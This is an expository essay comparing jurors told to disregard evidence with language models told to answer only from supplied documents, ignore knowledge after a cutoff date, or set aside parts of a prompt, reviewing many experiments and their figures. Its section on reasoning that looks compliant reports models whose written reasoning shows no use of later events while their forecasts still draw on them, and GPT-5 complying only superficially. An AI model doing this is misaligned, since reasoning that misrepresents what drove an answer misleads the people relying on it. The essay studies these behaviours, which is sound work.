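The sentencing result comes from far fewer people. After the researchers excluded one judge who had gone below the minimum sentence of 78 months, all 12 judges left in the comparison group gave the minimum. Of the 13 judges who learned about the minor and refused to raise the offence level, only six did. The other seven could give a longer sentence without breaking a rule, because it was within the permitted range.

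The most striking success involved the confession. The defendant, on trial for robbing a convenience store, had written in his confession that he threw away his mask and gun outside, a detail the police had not told him. This gave the judges strong reason to think him guilty, but 42 of the 53 who excluded the confession acquitted him.

It is not certain that the judges disregarded the evidence in either study, because the groups were too small to detect a modest effect. Wistrich and colleagues calculate that the search study had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10 points. For the confession, a rough calculation puts the true effect between a 12-point fall in convictions and an 18-point rise. Even an 18-point rise would be smaller than the 26-point rise that an excluded wiretap confession caused among lay participants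 in the experiment by Engel and colleagues. The two experiments used different cases, so this is only weak evidence that judges are better than lay people at disregarding confessions.

It is also unclear why the judges succeeded in these two cases, because the seven cases differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Both involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since judges have no reason to take the attorney-client privilege less seriously. They suggest that judges are more careful when an appeals court is likely to check the decision. An appeals court can reverse a conviction or a ruling on a search, but it seldom changes a damages award and can almost never overturn an acquittal. A simpler explanation for the search case is that many judges have a standard response to a police officer who claims to have smelled drugs, and they apply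 it without considering what the search found.

Experience on the bench did not make judges noticeably better at ignoring information. In the only earlier experiment on judges, by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos, judges learned that a defendant in an injury case had made safety changes after the accident. This inadmissible evidence influenced them about as much as it influenced ordinary adults. These results are awkward for Sklansky's comparison between jurors and judges, because judges put facts aside as part of their job and still did it badly in most of these cases.

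### How strong is the case against instructions?

Sklansky replies that lawyers and psychologists have read far more into the juror experiments than the results support. He lists 33 published studies in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired, and finds that researchers almost never reproduced each other's specific results. Some of this disagreement is to be expected with groups of 50 people, but it still means that no single experiment should carry much weight.

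Sklansky also shows that later authors misreported results in which instructions had worked. Researchers at the London School of Economics found in 1973 that mock jurors were more likely to convict a defendant who had a previous conviction for a similar offence. An instruction to disregard the conviction removed this effect completely in both a rape case and a theft case. Later articles variously reported that the instruction had worked in only one of the cases, had worked slightly, or had not worked at all. Sklansky suspects that scholars, like jurors, fit new evidence to what they already believe.

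Several of the experiments were also poor tests. Some had no group that heard the evidence without an instruction, which Sklansky likens to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill. The same limitation applies to the liquor store trial and largely to the study of judges. Other experiments used instructions that could not have worked. In one, the judge told jurors to use a defendant's record only to help determine who had robbed the bank. But the robber's identity was the main question in the case, so a juror could fully obey the instruction and still convict because of the record.

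Some researchers asked participants whether they believed the defendant was guilty, but real jurors have to decide how to vote, and their votes can differ from their beliefs. In one experiment that Sklansky cites, an instruction changed the verdicts of deliberating jurors without changing what they believed. Other researchers found no statistically significant effect and concluded that the instruction had none, although their samples may have been too small to detect one.

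Sklansky adds that publication bias probably makes instructions look less effective than they are, since journals are more likely to publish positive results. This is right for studies that compare instructed jurors with jurors who never heard the evidence, because a significant difference there means that the instruction failed. Other studies compare instructed jurors with jurors who heard the evidence and received no instruction. In those, a significant difference usually means that the instruction worked, so the bias makes instructions look more effective. The overall direction of the bias is hard to know.

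A more common criticism is that mock trials are short and their verdicts have no real consequences. Researchers have had little choice but to use them. In 1955 a University of Chicago team recorded the deliberations of several federal juries, and the public outcry led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries from the following decades and found that two-thirds used mock juries, which typically had 30 minutes to reach a verdict. Most of the experiments on instructions to disregard evidence had no deliberation, which probably makes the instructions look less effective than they are, because jurors who deliberate seem to follow them better.

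The low stakes of mock trials are less clearly a source of bias. Sklansky cites research that found no major, consistent differences between how mock and real jurors reason. Real stakes would give jurors a stronger reason to obey the judge, but also a stronger reason not to free someone they think is dangerous.

Sklansky considers imperfect instructions good enough if the errors that remain add little to the errors that trials make anyway. A rule meant to influence conduct outside court can also succeed even if jurors follow it imperfectly. The police will have less reason to search illegally if the evidence they find loses most of its value, and clients will still talk to their lawyers if the risk of exposure is small. This seems right about police and clients in general, but it is little help to a defendant whose own jury used evidence it was told to disregard.

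Devine and colleagues recount that in the 1950s and 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges what verdict they would have reached in about 3,500 jury trials. The judge and jury disagreed in 22% of them, which gives a rough measure of how much verdicts vary anyway. The 26-point effect of the excluded wiretap is of similar size, but it came from a deliberately ambiguous case. In most trials the other evidence probably points clearly one way, so an excluded item would change far fewer verdicts. Averaged over all trials, the errors that remain after jurors are told to disregard evidence are likely to be small compared with the ordinary disagreement between judges and juries, as Sklansky's argument requires. In a close case with vivid excluded evidence, they may be just as large.

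## Models told to answer only from the documents supplied

A language model told to answer only from certain documents, like a juror confined to the trial record, has to leave out information it learned elsewhere. It can be hard to tell whether the model has done so, because if a product manual and the training text agree, the answer will be the same whichever one the model used.

Researchers therefore give the model a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Suppose a model given no document answers that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*. A researcher then supplies a passage that names another director and asks again. The second answer shows whether the model relied on the passage or on its training.

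### Documents that contradict what a model learned

Early tests of this kind seemed to disagree. As Jeripity Venkata (2026) recounts in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Longpre's team swapped a wrong name into an existing passage, so the other details still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the wrong answer throughout. Jeripity Venkata thinks this difference explains the gap. It probably explains some of it, but the 2026 experiments did not vary the documents' coherence, and models changed a great deal between 2021 and 2024.

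Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and paired each question with one sentence asserting a wrong answer. In one test, the model saw only that sentence and the question. In another, it first answered from memory and then read that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, the prompt also told the model which source to trust. The table shows how often each model gave the answer in the supplied sentence.

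| Model | Document alone | After answering from memory | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

When given no instruction about sources, most of the models almost always followed a single document. They followed it less often once they had committed to an answer of their own, especially on well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a fact was by its subject's Wikipedia traffic. After committing to an answer, Claude switched to the document's answer on 95% of the most obscure third of questions but only 72% of the best-known third. Llama's rate fell from 85% to 54%, while Gemini's barely changed.

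The commitment had little effect on the commercial models unless it was a real turn in the conversation. When a single message told GPT-5.5 what it had supposedly said before, the model still followed the document 98% of the time.

The strict instruction began "Based ONLY on the following document" and forbade the use of prior knowledge. Models given this instruction followed the document almost every time. But most of them already followed a single document 96% to 99% of the time with no instruction, and only Llama had much room to improve. The result shows that the instruction does no harm here, and it is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can avoid using what it knows.

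Telling the models to use their own knowledge instead was a harder test, because the document was still in the prompt. Assuming the models would almost never have given the planted answer without the document, closure (the share of the document's effect that the instruction removed) was about 92% for Claude but only about a quarter for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have done worse partly because it often had no good alternative to the planted answer, since it answered only 40% of the questions correctly from memory. Fame mattered here too, with Llama following the document on 56% of the obscure questions and 27% of the well-known ones.

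The percentages for this instruction leave out answers that matched neither source. Including them makes the range across models roughly 5% to 63%, instead of 6% to 71%.

A single blunt sentence is also easier to follow than a real document. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) gave models web pages averaging 2,347 words on questions such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, and told them to answer yes or no "based on the given contextual knowledge". When the page supported the wrong answer, GPT-4o still gave the medically correct one 64.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when it had no page. Those correct answers are better for patients, but they break an instruction to report what the page claims. GPT-4o is an old model, and the instruction was milder than "ONLY". Even so, near-total compliance may not extend to long documents that state their claims less directly.

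### Documents that leave the answer out

A model can still answer from a document that contradicts its training. If the documents don't contain the answer, a model that follows the instruction has to abstain, and any correct answer has to come from memory or luck.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". The prompt strictly instructed the models to answer "using only the provided facts", then stated that no facts were available.

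Canedo scored the answers by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. Precision, P, is the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer. Recall, R, is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "South Korea" and the model writes "Seoul, South Korea", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. A refusal or an answer with no correct words scores 0.

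When given no facts, the models averaged 0.035 under the strict instruction and 0.299 when asked to answer to the best of their knowledge. The strict instruction therefore removed about 88% of the score they could achieve from memory. This is better evidence of restraint than the test with planted answers, because the models had correct answers available and mostly did not give them. A second strict instruction lowered the score to 0.019, so the exact wording mattered little. Models given facts about an unrelated subject also scored low under the strict instruction, at 0.005.

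The same effect had misled Canedo at first. In an earlier comparison, one group of prompts included the correct facts and the strict instruction, while the other included no facts and let the models answer from memory. On questions that required three or four linked facts, the models did worse with the facts than without them, which seemed to show that the facts confused them. Canedo retracted the finding after giving both groups the strict instruction. The facts then clearly helped on questions with three links, but the result for four links was inconclusive.

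In these tests, the prompt stated outright that there were no facts. It is harder to notice that a relevant passage lacks the one fact needed to answer a question. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took passages that contained the answer to a question and made a second version of each by replacing, removing or blurring the key information. They told 39 models to answer only from the passage, or to respond "I don't know" if it was insufficient. All were open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights, and versions with and without written reasoning were counted separately.

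Most models answered too often when the passage supplied was insufficient. Gemma 4 31B answered 23% of these questions, and Qwen3.6 27B answered 28%. Even the best performer, Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning, made the right choice on both versions of a question only 75% of the time. Reasoning usually increased the number of questions answered from insufficient passages, as it did for ten of the twelve Qwen models tested with and without it. For Qwen3.6 27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%.

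Many of the unwarranted answers were wrong, so the models were guessing or misreading the passage. But every model also gave some correct answers that the passage no longer supported, which the researchers call leakage of internal knowledge. A few of these may be lucky guesses, but leakage rose with size in most model families, as expected if larger models remember more. The researchers suggest that training is partly responsible, because it often rewards correct answers and counts appropriate abstentions as errors.

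These results are much less encouraging than Canedo's. The passages were more tempting than an empty list of facts, and the models were mostly smaller than the commercial ones Canedo tested. Either difference could explain the gap, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models.

### Passages that are true but do not apply

Chatbots that work from documents often search a large collection first and paste the results into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search may return a true passage about the wrong year or place. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built 959 multiple-choice questions around this problem in *MISLEADQA*. One is about Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25. The inapplicable passage correctly gives the rate a year later, $5.15. Each question also has an option for insufficient information.

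The researchers tested six open-weight models and, for this comparison, counted only the questions each model answered correctly with no passage. When they then added the inapplicable passage, with no instruction about how to use it, the models still answered correctly 57% of the time. The models chose the lure, the wrong answer suggested by the passage, 29% of the time and abstained 12% of the time.

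The researchers then added a "context-faithful" instruction for the models to answer only from applicable passages, not to correct those passages with outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable evidence was missing or conflicting. Correct answers fell from 57% to 7%, lures from 29% to 15%, and abstentions rose from 12% to 78%.

The instruction requires the model to abstain here, because the passage does not settle the question and the model may not use its memory. Under an ordinary accuracy score, those abstentions would count as errors and the fall to 7% would look like a serious failure. The remaining correct answers violate the instruction, just as a juror violates the rules by reaching the right verdict from a newspaper. The lure answers are also failures, because the model used a passage that did not apply.

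Some of those failures may occur because the models misread the passage. In a separate test with 200 of the questions, the models recognised only 62% of the time that the passage did not apply, even though it stated the year, place or entity explicitly. But without the context-faithful instruction, they still chose the lure on 20% of the questions where they had separately judged the passage inapplicable.

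The correct response changes with the passages supplied. The table shows how often the models gave the response that the instruction requires.

| Passages supplied | Required response | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but inapplicable | Abstain | 12% | 78% |
| False | The false answer | 75% | 69% |
| Correct | The correct answer | 99% | 91% |
| Correct and inapplicable | The correct answer | 99% | 94% |
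| Correct and false | Abstain | 2% | 44% |

The third row shows a loss of accuracy that Canedo could not measure, because Canedo's prompts produced differently formatted answers and a small change in the scoring reversed the result. When the models were given only the correct passage, the instruction lowered their accuracy from 99% to 91%, even though they had no reason to abstain or choose another answer. A company whose documents usually contain the answer would lose some correct answers, but it would also get fewer unsupported ones when the documents lack the answer.

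Whether a model succeeds in the row for false passages depends on how success is defined. A model that answers only from a document has to repeat the document's mistakes, but it has still followed its instruction, much as a jury that believes a lying witness has still decided on the record. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) treats the same behaviour as a failure. The small models Setiawan tested abstained reliably when evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions for which the researcher had altered a passage to support a wrong answer. Setiawan points out that these prompts instruct the model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and a false passage can look sufficient.

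When a correct and a false passage appear together, their order can affect the answer more than it should. Without the instruction, the models that Wang and colleagues tested chose the false answer 4% of the time when the correct passage came first and 38% when the false one did. Search systems usually put their highest-ranked passages first, so a false passage ranked at the top could make a false answer much more likely.

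The six models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Larger models may do better, but the results for Qwen make it doubtful that reasoning alone would help.

### Judging when to abstain

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) covers six reasons for a model to abstain. The passage may be ambiguous, contradict itself or omit something essential. The question may rest on a false premise, require a level of detail that the passage lacks, or call for an opinion that facts cannot settle. For example, a passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or report two people's salaries when the question is about a city's average income.

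The researchers took questions that leading models could answer and had four of those models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, introduce defects of varying severity, some mild enough that a competent reader could still answer. The models under test had to answer or choose a code for their reason for refusing. On questions with one document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, refusing for the right reason 73% of the time. With several documents, it scored 36%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47%.

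Those figures overstate how often the models answered when they should have refused, because they also count a refusal for the wrong reason as a failure. On the questions with one document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those it should have refused. But it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered, and it identified the right reason for refusing only 54% of the time. Models that answered fewer of the questions they should have refused tended to refuse more of the answerable ones (a correlation of −0.78).

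A criminal court settles this trade-off in advance by telling jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. The prompts in these experiments mostly tell a model to abstain if the evidence is insufficient, but don't specify how much is enough, so each model in effect applies its own threshold. These thresholds vary a lot. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 26% of the answerable tasks, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude also caught every case of contradictory evidence, while many of the other models missed contradictions because they relied on a single source.

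Muhamed and colleagues found that allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason at greater length improved its refusals by less than one percentage point. Training on people's or models' preferences between answers helped more, at least in one family of open-weight models.

The trade-off has persisted in newer systems. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on answerable and unanswerable questions, with and without document retrieval. Without retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash correctly declined only 3.7% of the unanswerable questions. After one round of retrieval, it declined 71.3% and attempted 95% of the answerable ones. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more of the unanswerable questions (87.7%) but attempted only 79% of the answerable ones. Retrieval evidently makes a model much more likely to decline unanswerable questions, though Gemini 3 Flash still failed to decline more than a quarter of them.

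Whether a model abstains also depends on whether the test allows it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave Claude models scientific questions after removing the data needed to answer them. It reports that a measure of the models' sensitivity to the missing data rose from 0.25 to 0.44 when the researchers added an option stating that the data were insufficient. Li and colleagues' forecasting test requires a probability, so a model that cannot set aside what it knows cannot abstain.

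## Models told to reason as if later events were unknown

People who learn how something turned out find it hard to judge what they would have expected beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It affects jurors who have read about a case in the news, and language models have a similar problem when researchers ask them to forecast an election whose result was in their training text.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes, which for the war were a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a sentence reporting one outcome as fact, with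 a different outcome for each group, so most of these reports were false. In every comparison, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Among English-speaking students, those who read only the passage gave the British a 34% chance of winning, and those who read that the British had won gave them 57%.

In a second experiment, every student read an outcome and an instruction to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high. This is a closure of only about 15%, and the improvement was small enough to be chance. (The passage about the Gurkas showed almost no bias this time, but the other three showed plenty.)

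Fischhoff also asked the students how much each fact mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Students told to ignore the victory believed they would have seen that this fact was important anyway. In the liquor store trial, by contrast, jurors rated the admissible evidence the same whether or not they had heard the excluded item. An outcome may be harder to set aside than a piece of testimony because it shows people what all the other facts led to.

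FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the result and two failed ones. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 people, so the bias is probably real, but the 15% is only a rough figure.

### Why researchers want models to forget

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Forecasting researchers have few events after that date on which to test a new model. They have even fewer when they compare several models, because a fair comparison can only use events after the latest cutoff.

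Finance researchers have a similar problem with backtests, which run a trading strategy on old data to see what it would have earned. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, point out that a model with a 2025 cutoff was trained on data showing how the share prices of companies like Nvidia moved between 2010 and 2020. Its trades may therefore look skillful when it is only recalling what happened. Testing it on the months since its cutoff avoids this problem, but that period is too short to separate skill from luck. Models trained only on text from before a given date, such as *DatedGPT* (2026), are one alternative, but telling an existing model to forget would cost much less if it worked.

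### A cutoff instruction on forecasting questions

Li and colleagues gave nine models about 475 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the models' earliest reported knowledge cutoff, and the rest resolved after the latest one. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date by which none of the questions had resolved. If the models could comply, they would do no better on the questions that resolved earlier than on those that resolved later.

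The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 that a new country would join NATO in 2023. One did, so the score was (1 − 1)² = 0. It gave a probability of 0.67 that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. None did, so the score was (0.67 − 0)² = 0.45. The NATO question was about the period the model had to ignore, and its reasoning cited approval by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which came after January 1, 2023.

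The models seem to have averaged about 0.11 on the old questions with no instruction and about 0.24 on the new ones. If the instruction closed 48% of that gap, the overall figure given earlier, that would mean it worsened their score on the old questions to about 0.17.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap between old and new questions for business, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. These figures imply initial gaps of roughly 0.11 and 0.17, so the models had a considerable advantage on old questions in both subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily covered events such as elections are more deeply encoded and therefore harder to suppress. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that some models were less likely to follow a false document about a famous subject, but neither experiment varied the amount of coverage directly.

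### Reasoning that looks compliant

Li and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before answering, hoping this would help them keep to the cutoff. It made little difference. With the cutoff instruction, the remaining gap was slightly larger when models reasoned in writing than when they answered directly.

The three models that the researchers classed as reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, had larger gaps than the other six. The gap was 0.086 for the reasoning models and 0.064 for the others when they answered directly, and 0.097 and 0.067 when the researchers asked for written reasoning. Yet GPT-4o found no reference to information from after the cutoff in 98.8% of the reasoning models' written traces, compared with 98.2% of the others'. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36 traces.

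In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to estimate the probability that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. It reasoned that lasting ceasefires are rare within a year, suggested a starting figure of 10% to 20%, and settled on 4%. Nothing in the quoted reasoning breaks the rule. A careful forecaster in 2022 might also have said 4%, so this one answer can't show whether the model used its knowledge of later events, and its effect is visible only in the average over many questions.

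The researchers think that training rewards models both for correct answers and for reasoning that looks obedient, so models learn to write acceptable reasons for answers they already have. That is plausible, but the larger gaps are weak evidence for it. A gap is the part of a model's advantage that remains after the instruction, so a model that knew more outcomes to begin with would have a larger gap even if the instruction removed the same share. The grouping is also debatable, because the six "non-reasoning" models include two that OpenAI released as reasoning models.

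### Whether the later questions were harder

Li and colleagues used a natural experiment, a comparison in which researchers don't assign the conditions, to address the objection that the new questions may simply have been harder to forecast. They took questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's reported cutoff of September 2024 but before the January 2025 cutoff they used for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the questions were just hard, both models should have struggled.

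| Questions | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff only | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| After both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek did much better than GPT-5.1 on the late 2024 questions, but no better on questions that neither model could have seen. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date. Human forecasters on Metaculus found the old and new questions about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

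DeepSeek's training data may have included the outcomes, or only more of the news leading up to them. The difference doesn't matter for a test of compliance, because the instruction ruled out using either.

### Models that stop claiming to know

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, distinguish a model's stated knowledge from its ability to answer questions. Their test, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions.

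One fact tested is the US inflation rate in June 2023, with possible answers of 2.8%, 3.0% (the correct one), 3.2% and 3.4%. In the simplest version, the researchers ask only for the value. In another, they ask the model to predict it and offer each value twice, once with a statement that the model already knows the outcome and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome. In the dated version, they add "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" at the beginning and ask the model to answer as it would have on that day.

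A model could often answer correctly by repeating the previous month's figure, so the researchers left such cases out of the accuracy score. They also adjusted for the Federal Reserve's tendency to leave interest rates unchanged. Guessing would be correct on about 27% of the remaining 1,340 "controlled" facts.

| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, dated | Accuracy, no date | Accuracy, dated |
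|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

Giving GPT-5 a date almost eliminated its claims to know the outcome but barely changed its accuracy, so it complied only superficially. It answered 83% of the dated questions correctly when they concerned facts from before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 39% for later facts. DeepSeek claimed to know the outcome more often when given a date, so it did not comply even superficially.

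GPT-5's reports of its own knowledge were also unreliable when the prompt gave no date. When the researchers asked it to recall the values, it reported knowing only 38% of them, although it could answer 76% of the controlled facts. Keeping only the facts that a model reports not knowing may not clean up a backtest, because GPT-5 answered 75% of those facts correctly within the period its knowledge covered.

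An instruction closed about half the gap in Li and colleagues' study but almost none of it in Qian and colleagues' study. One reason may be that Qian and colleagues only told the model to assume a date and did not explicitly forbid it to use later information. The studies also measure forgetting differently. Suppose a model's training data shows that an event happened, and the instruction lowers the model's forecast from 95% to 75%. Its Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625, which counts as partial forgetting, but it would still pick the same answer in a multiple-choice test.

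Instructions to ignore later events have also failed in other studies of economic data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models often reproduced historical figures almost exactly, even when told to respect historical boundaries.

A stronger instruction did not fix backtests either. Li, Wang and Ma ranked eleven small models by how well they traded an S&P 500 index fund in backtests covering 2010 to 2020, and again in 2025, after all the models' cutoffs. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 with the usual prompt, which already warned against using later knowledge, and 0.48 with a more forceful version. With only eleven models and one later year, the difference is weak evidence that the forceful version did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

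### Dates as cues

Just naming a date can bring later events into a model's answer. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly summaries of US economic data and asked for trading ideas. One version left out the date and anything that would identify it, and another was identical except that it included the date.

Jia compared how often the models bet on falling prices in crisis months, such as those in late 2008, and in calm years. Adding the date to the data widened this difference by 14 to 33 percentage points in all six 2026 models. When Jia put false dates on the data, the models' pessimism tended to match the false date rather than the real one. The three 2024 models for which Jia could measure the effect did not show it.

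Jia did not tell the models to ignore later events, so the experiment does not show that cutoff instructions are counterproductive. But telling a model to assume that it is September 2008 also cues information about the financial crisis.

Jia also estimated when each model's knowledge of the economic data ended. For the seven models whose developers stated a cutoff, knowledge ended three to eight months before that date in five, at the stated date in one, and a month after it in one. Qian and colleagues found a much larger gap for Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021 although its stated cutoff is December 2023. Testing a model on events after its stated cutoff therefore seems fairly safe, but a researcher cannot assume that it knows everything up to that date.

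This complicates the natural experiment. On FinDendro's facts, the knowledge of both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 (the predecessor of GPT-5.1) ended in the third quarter of 2024. But FinDendro asks for exact monthly figures, and a model could have read the political news of late 2024 without retaining the figures. DeepSeek's lower score on the late 2024 questions suggests that it had read that news.

### Studies that found date instructions more effective

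Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of question in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* and reached a more favourable conclusion. Telling models that their memory ended at a given date succeeded on 82.5% of questions about facts that had changed and 70.0% of questions about words that were new or had changed meaning. It succeeded on only 19.2% of questions whose answers depended indirectly on a later event. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came after the cutoff.

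For the factual and indirect questions, the researchers offered the model two answers and counted a success if it switched after the instruction. For word meanings, they counted any movement towards the older meaning. These measures show that an instruction had an effect, but the researchers did not compare the results with those of a model that had never learned the later information.

Models can also pass the factual questions by using the knowledge they are supposed to lack. One question asks whether women may compete in Olympic shooting, with the cutoff set at 1956. The right answer is no, and a model can work it out, as a historian could, by remembering that the rules changed later. Passing this way is little evidence that a model can forecast without using what it knows about later events, though the skill is useful for a chatbot that plays a character from the past.

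The indirect questions are closer to forecasting, and the reasoning models did far better on them. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, compared with 13% to 20% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. This seems to conflict with the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found for reasoning models. But a model can derive the answers to many of the indirect questions, for instance from the fact that the Olympics take place every four years, whereas forecasting questions usually have no such rule.

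*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reused these questions and added a stricter measure, which counted only answers that would be right at the cutoff. The looser measure counted any changed answer. With the basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of the indirect questions by the loose measure and 51% by the strict one. Gao and colleagues had reported 14% for the same model and instruction. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff, and the answer format may also have differed, so success rates on such tests depend on details of the design.

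Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its strict score, to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning brought up later events. The score rose to 66% when the model instead restated its cutoff in a sentence and then briefly recalled relevant facts with their dates.

The same addition raised Llama 3.3 70B's success from 72% to 90% on a new test, which asks whether a named historical event has ever occurred and sets the cutoff between zero and nine years before it. The correct answer is always no, so a model can again pass by comparing two dates. With the basic instruction, success was lowest (67%) when the cutoff fell in the year of the event and highest (75%) when it fell nine years earlier. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found a similar pattern over much shorter periods, with later information leaking into 40% of answers when the cutoff was one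 day before the event and 28% when it was 30 days before. These results suggest that models have the most trouble keeping to a cutoff when the event comes soon after it, and forecasting tests often ask about events only weeks or months away.

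## Models told to ignore something in the prompt

Telling a model to ignore part of its prompt is the closest match to a judge telling jurors to disregard stricken testimony. Two 2026 studies of such instructions seem to contradict each other. In one, hardship stories had almost no effect on how models decided loans and other applications. In the other, an earlier score lowered the grades models gave a text, and a warning to disregard the score did not help.

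### Hardship stories in applications

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, eight models decided nine cases, such as that of a mortgage applicant whose credit score of 672 fell short of the required 680. Some prompts added a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger, and marked it as inadmissible. Others added a neutral passage, such as one about a botanical garden.

The stories barely changed the approval rate overall, and the most emotional ones had no more effect than the mildest. The researchers also tried versions in which a story seemed more likely to matter.

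| Version | Change in approvals (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Story marked inadmissible | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| Story labelled "applicant statement", no instruction to ignore it | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| Rules against such stories removed, story placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| More persuasive stories written by another model | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |
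| An academic case that turned on "substantial progress" | +8.2 | −1.5 to +17.9 |

The stories had no clear effect even when the prompt did not tell the models to ignore them, so the instruction had nothing to correct, as with the prior convictions that Engel and colleagues tested. Closure is therefore meaningless here. The study shows that these models gave little or no weight to hardship stories when they had rules to apply, but not that they can set aside something that would otherwise have swayed them.

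The stories were also unlikely to change decisions in these cases. A score of 672 is below the 680 minimum whatever the applicant has suffered, and a human loan officer with the same rule might well refuse too. The researchers wrote the stories to contain nothing relevant to the decision, but a real account of hardship might reveal, for example, that the applicant's income is unstable. The largest shift came in a case that required judgement, though its interval includes zero and it was one of many comparisons. In the immigration cases, the effect was small but statistically clear, and largest for Llama 3 8B, at 6.1 points.

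The models generally changed their decisions when told to. When the researchers added a line before the rules telling the models to approve regardless, approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that barely responded.

The paper estimates that emotional stories affect models about a hundred times less than they affect people. It measures the effect with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

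h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

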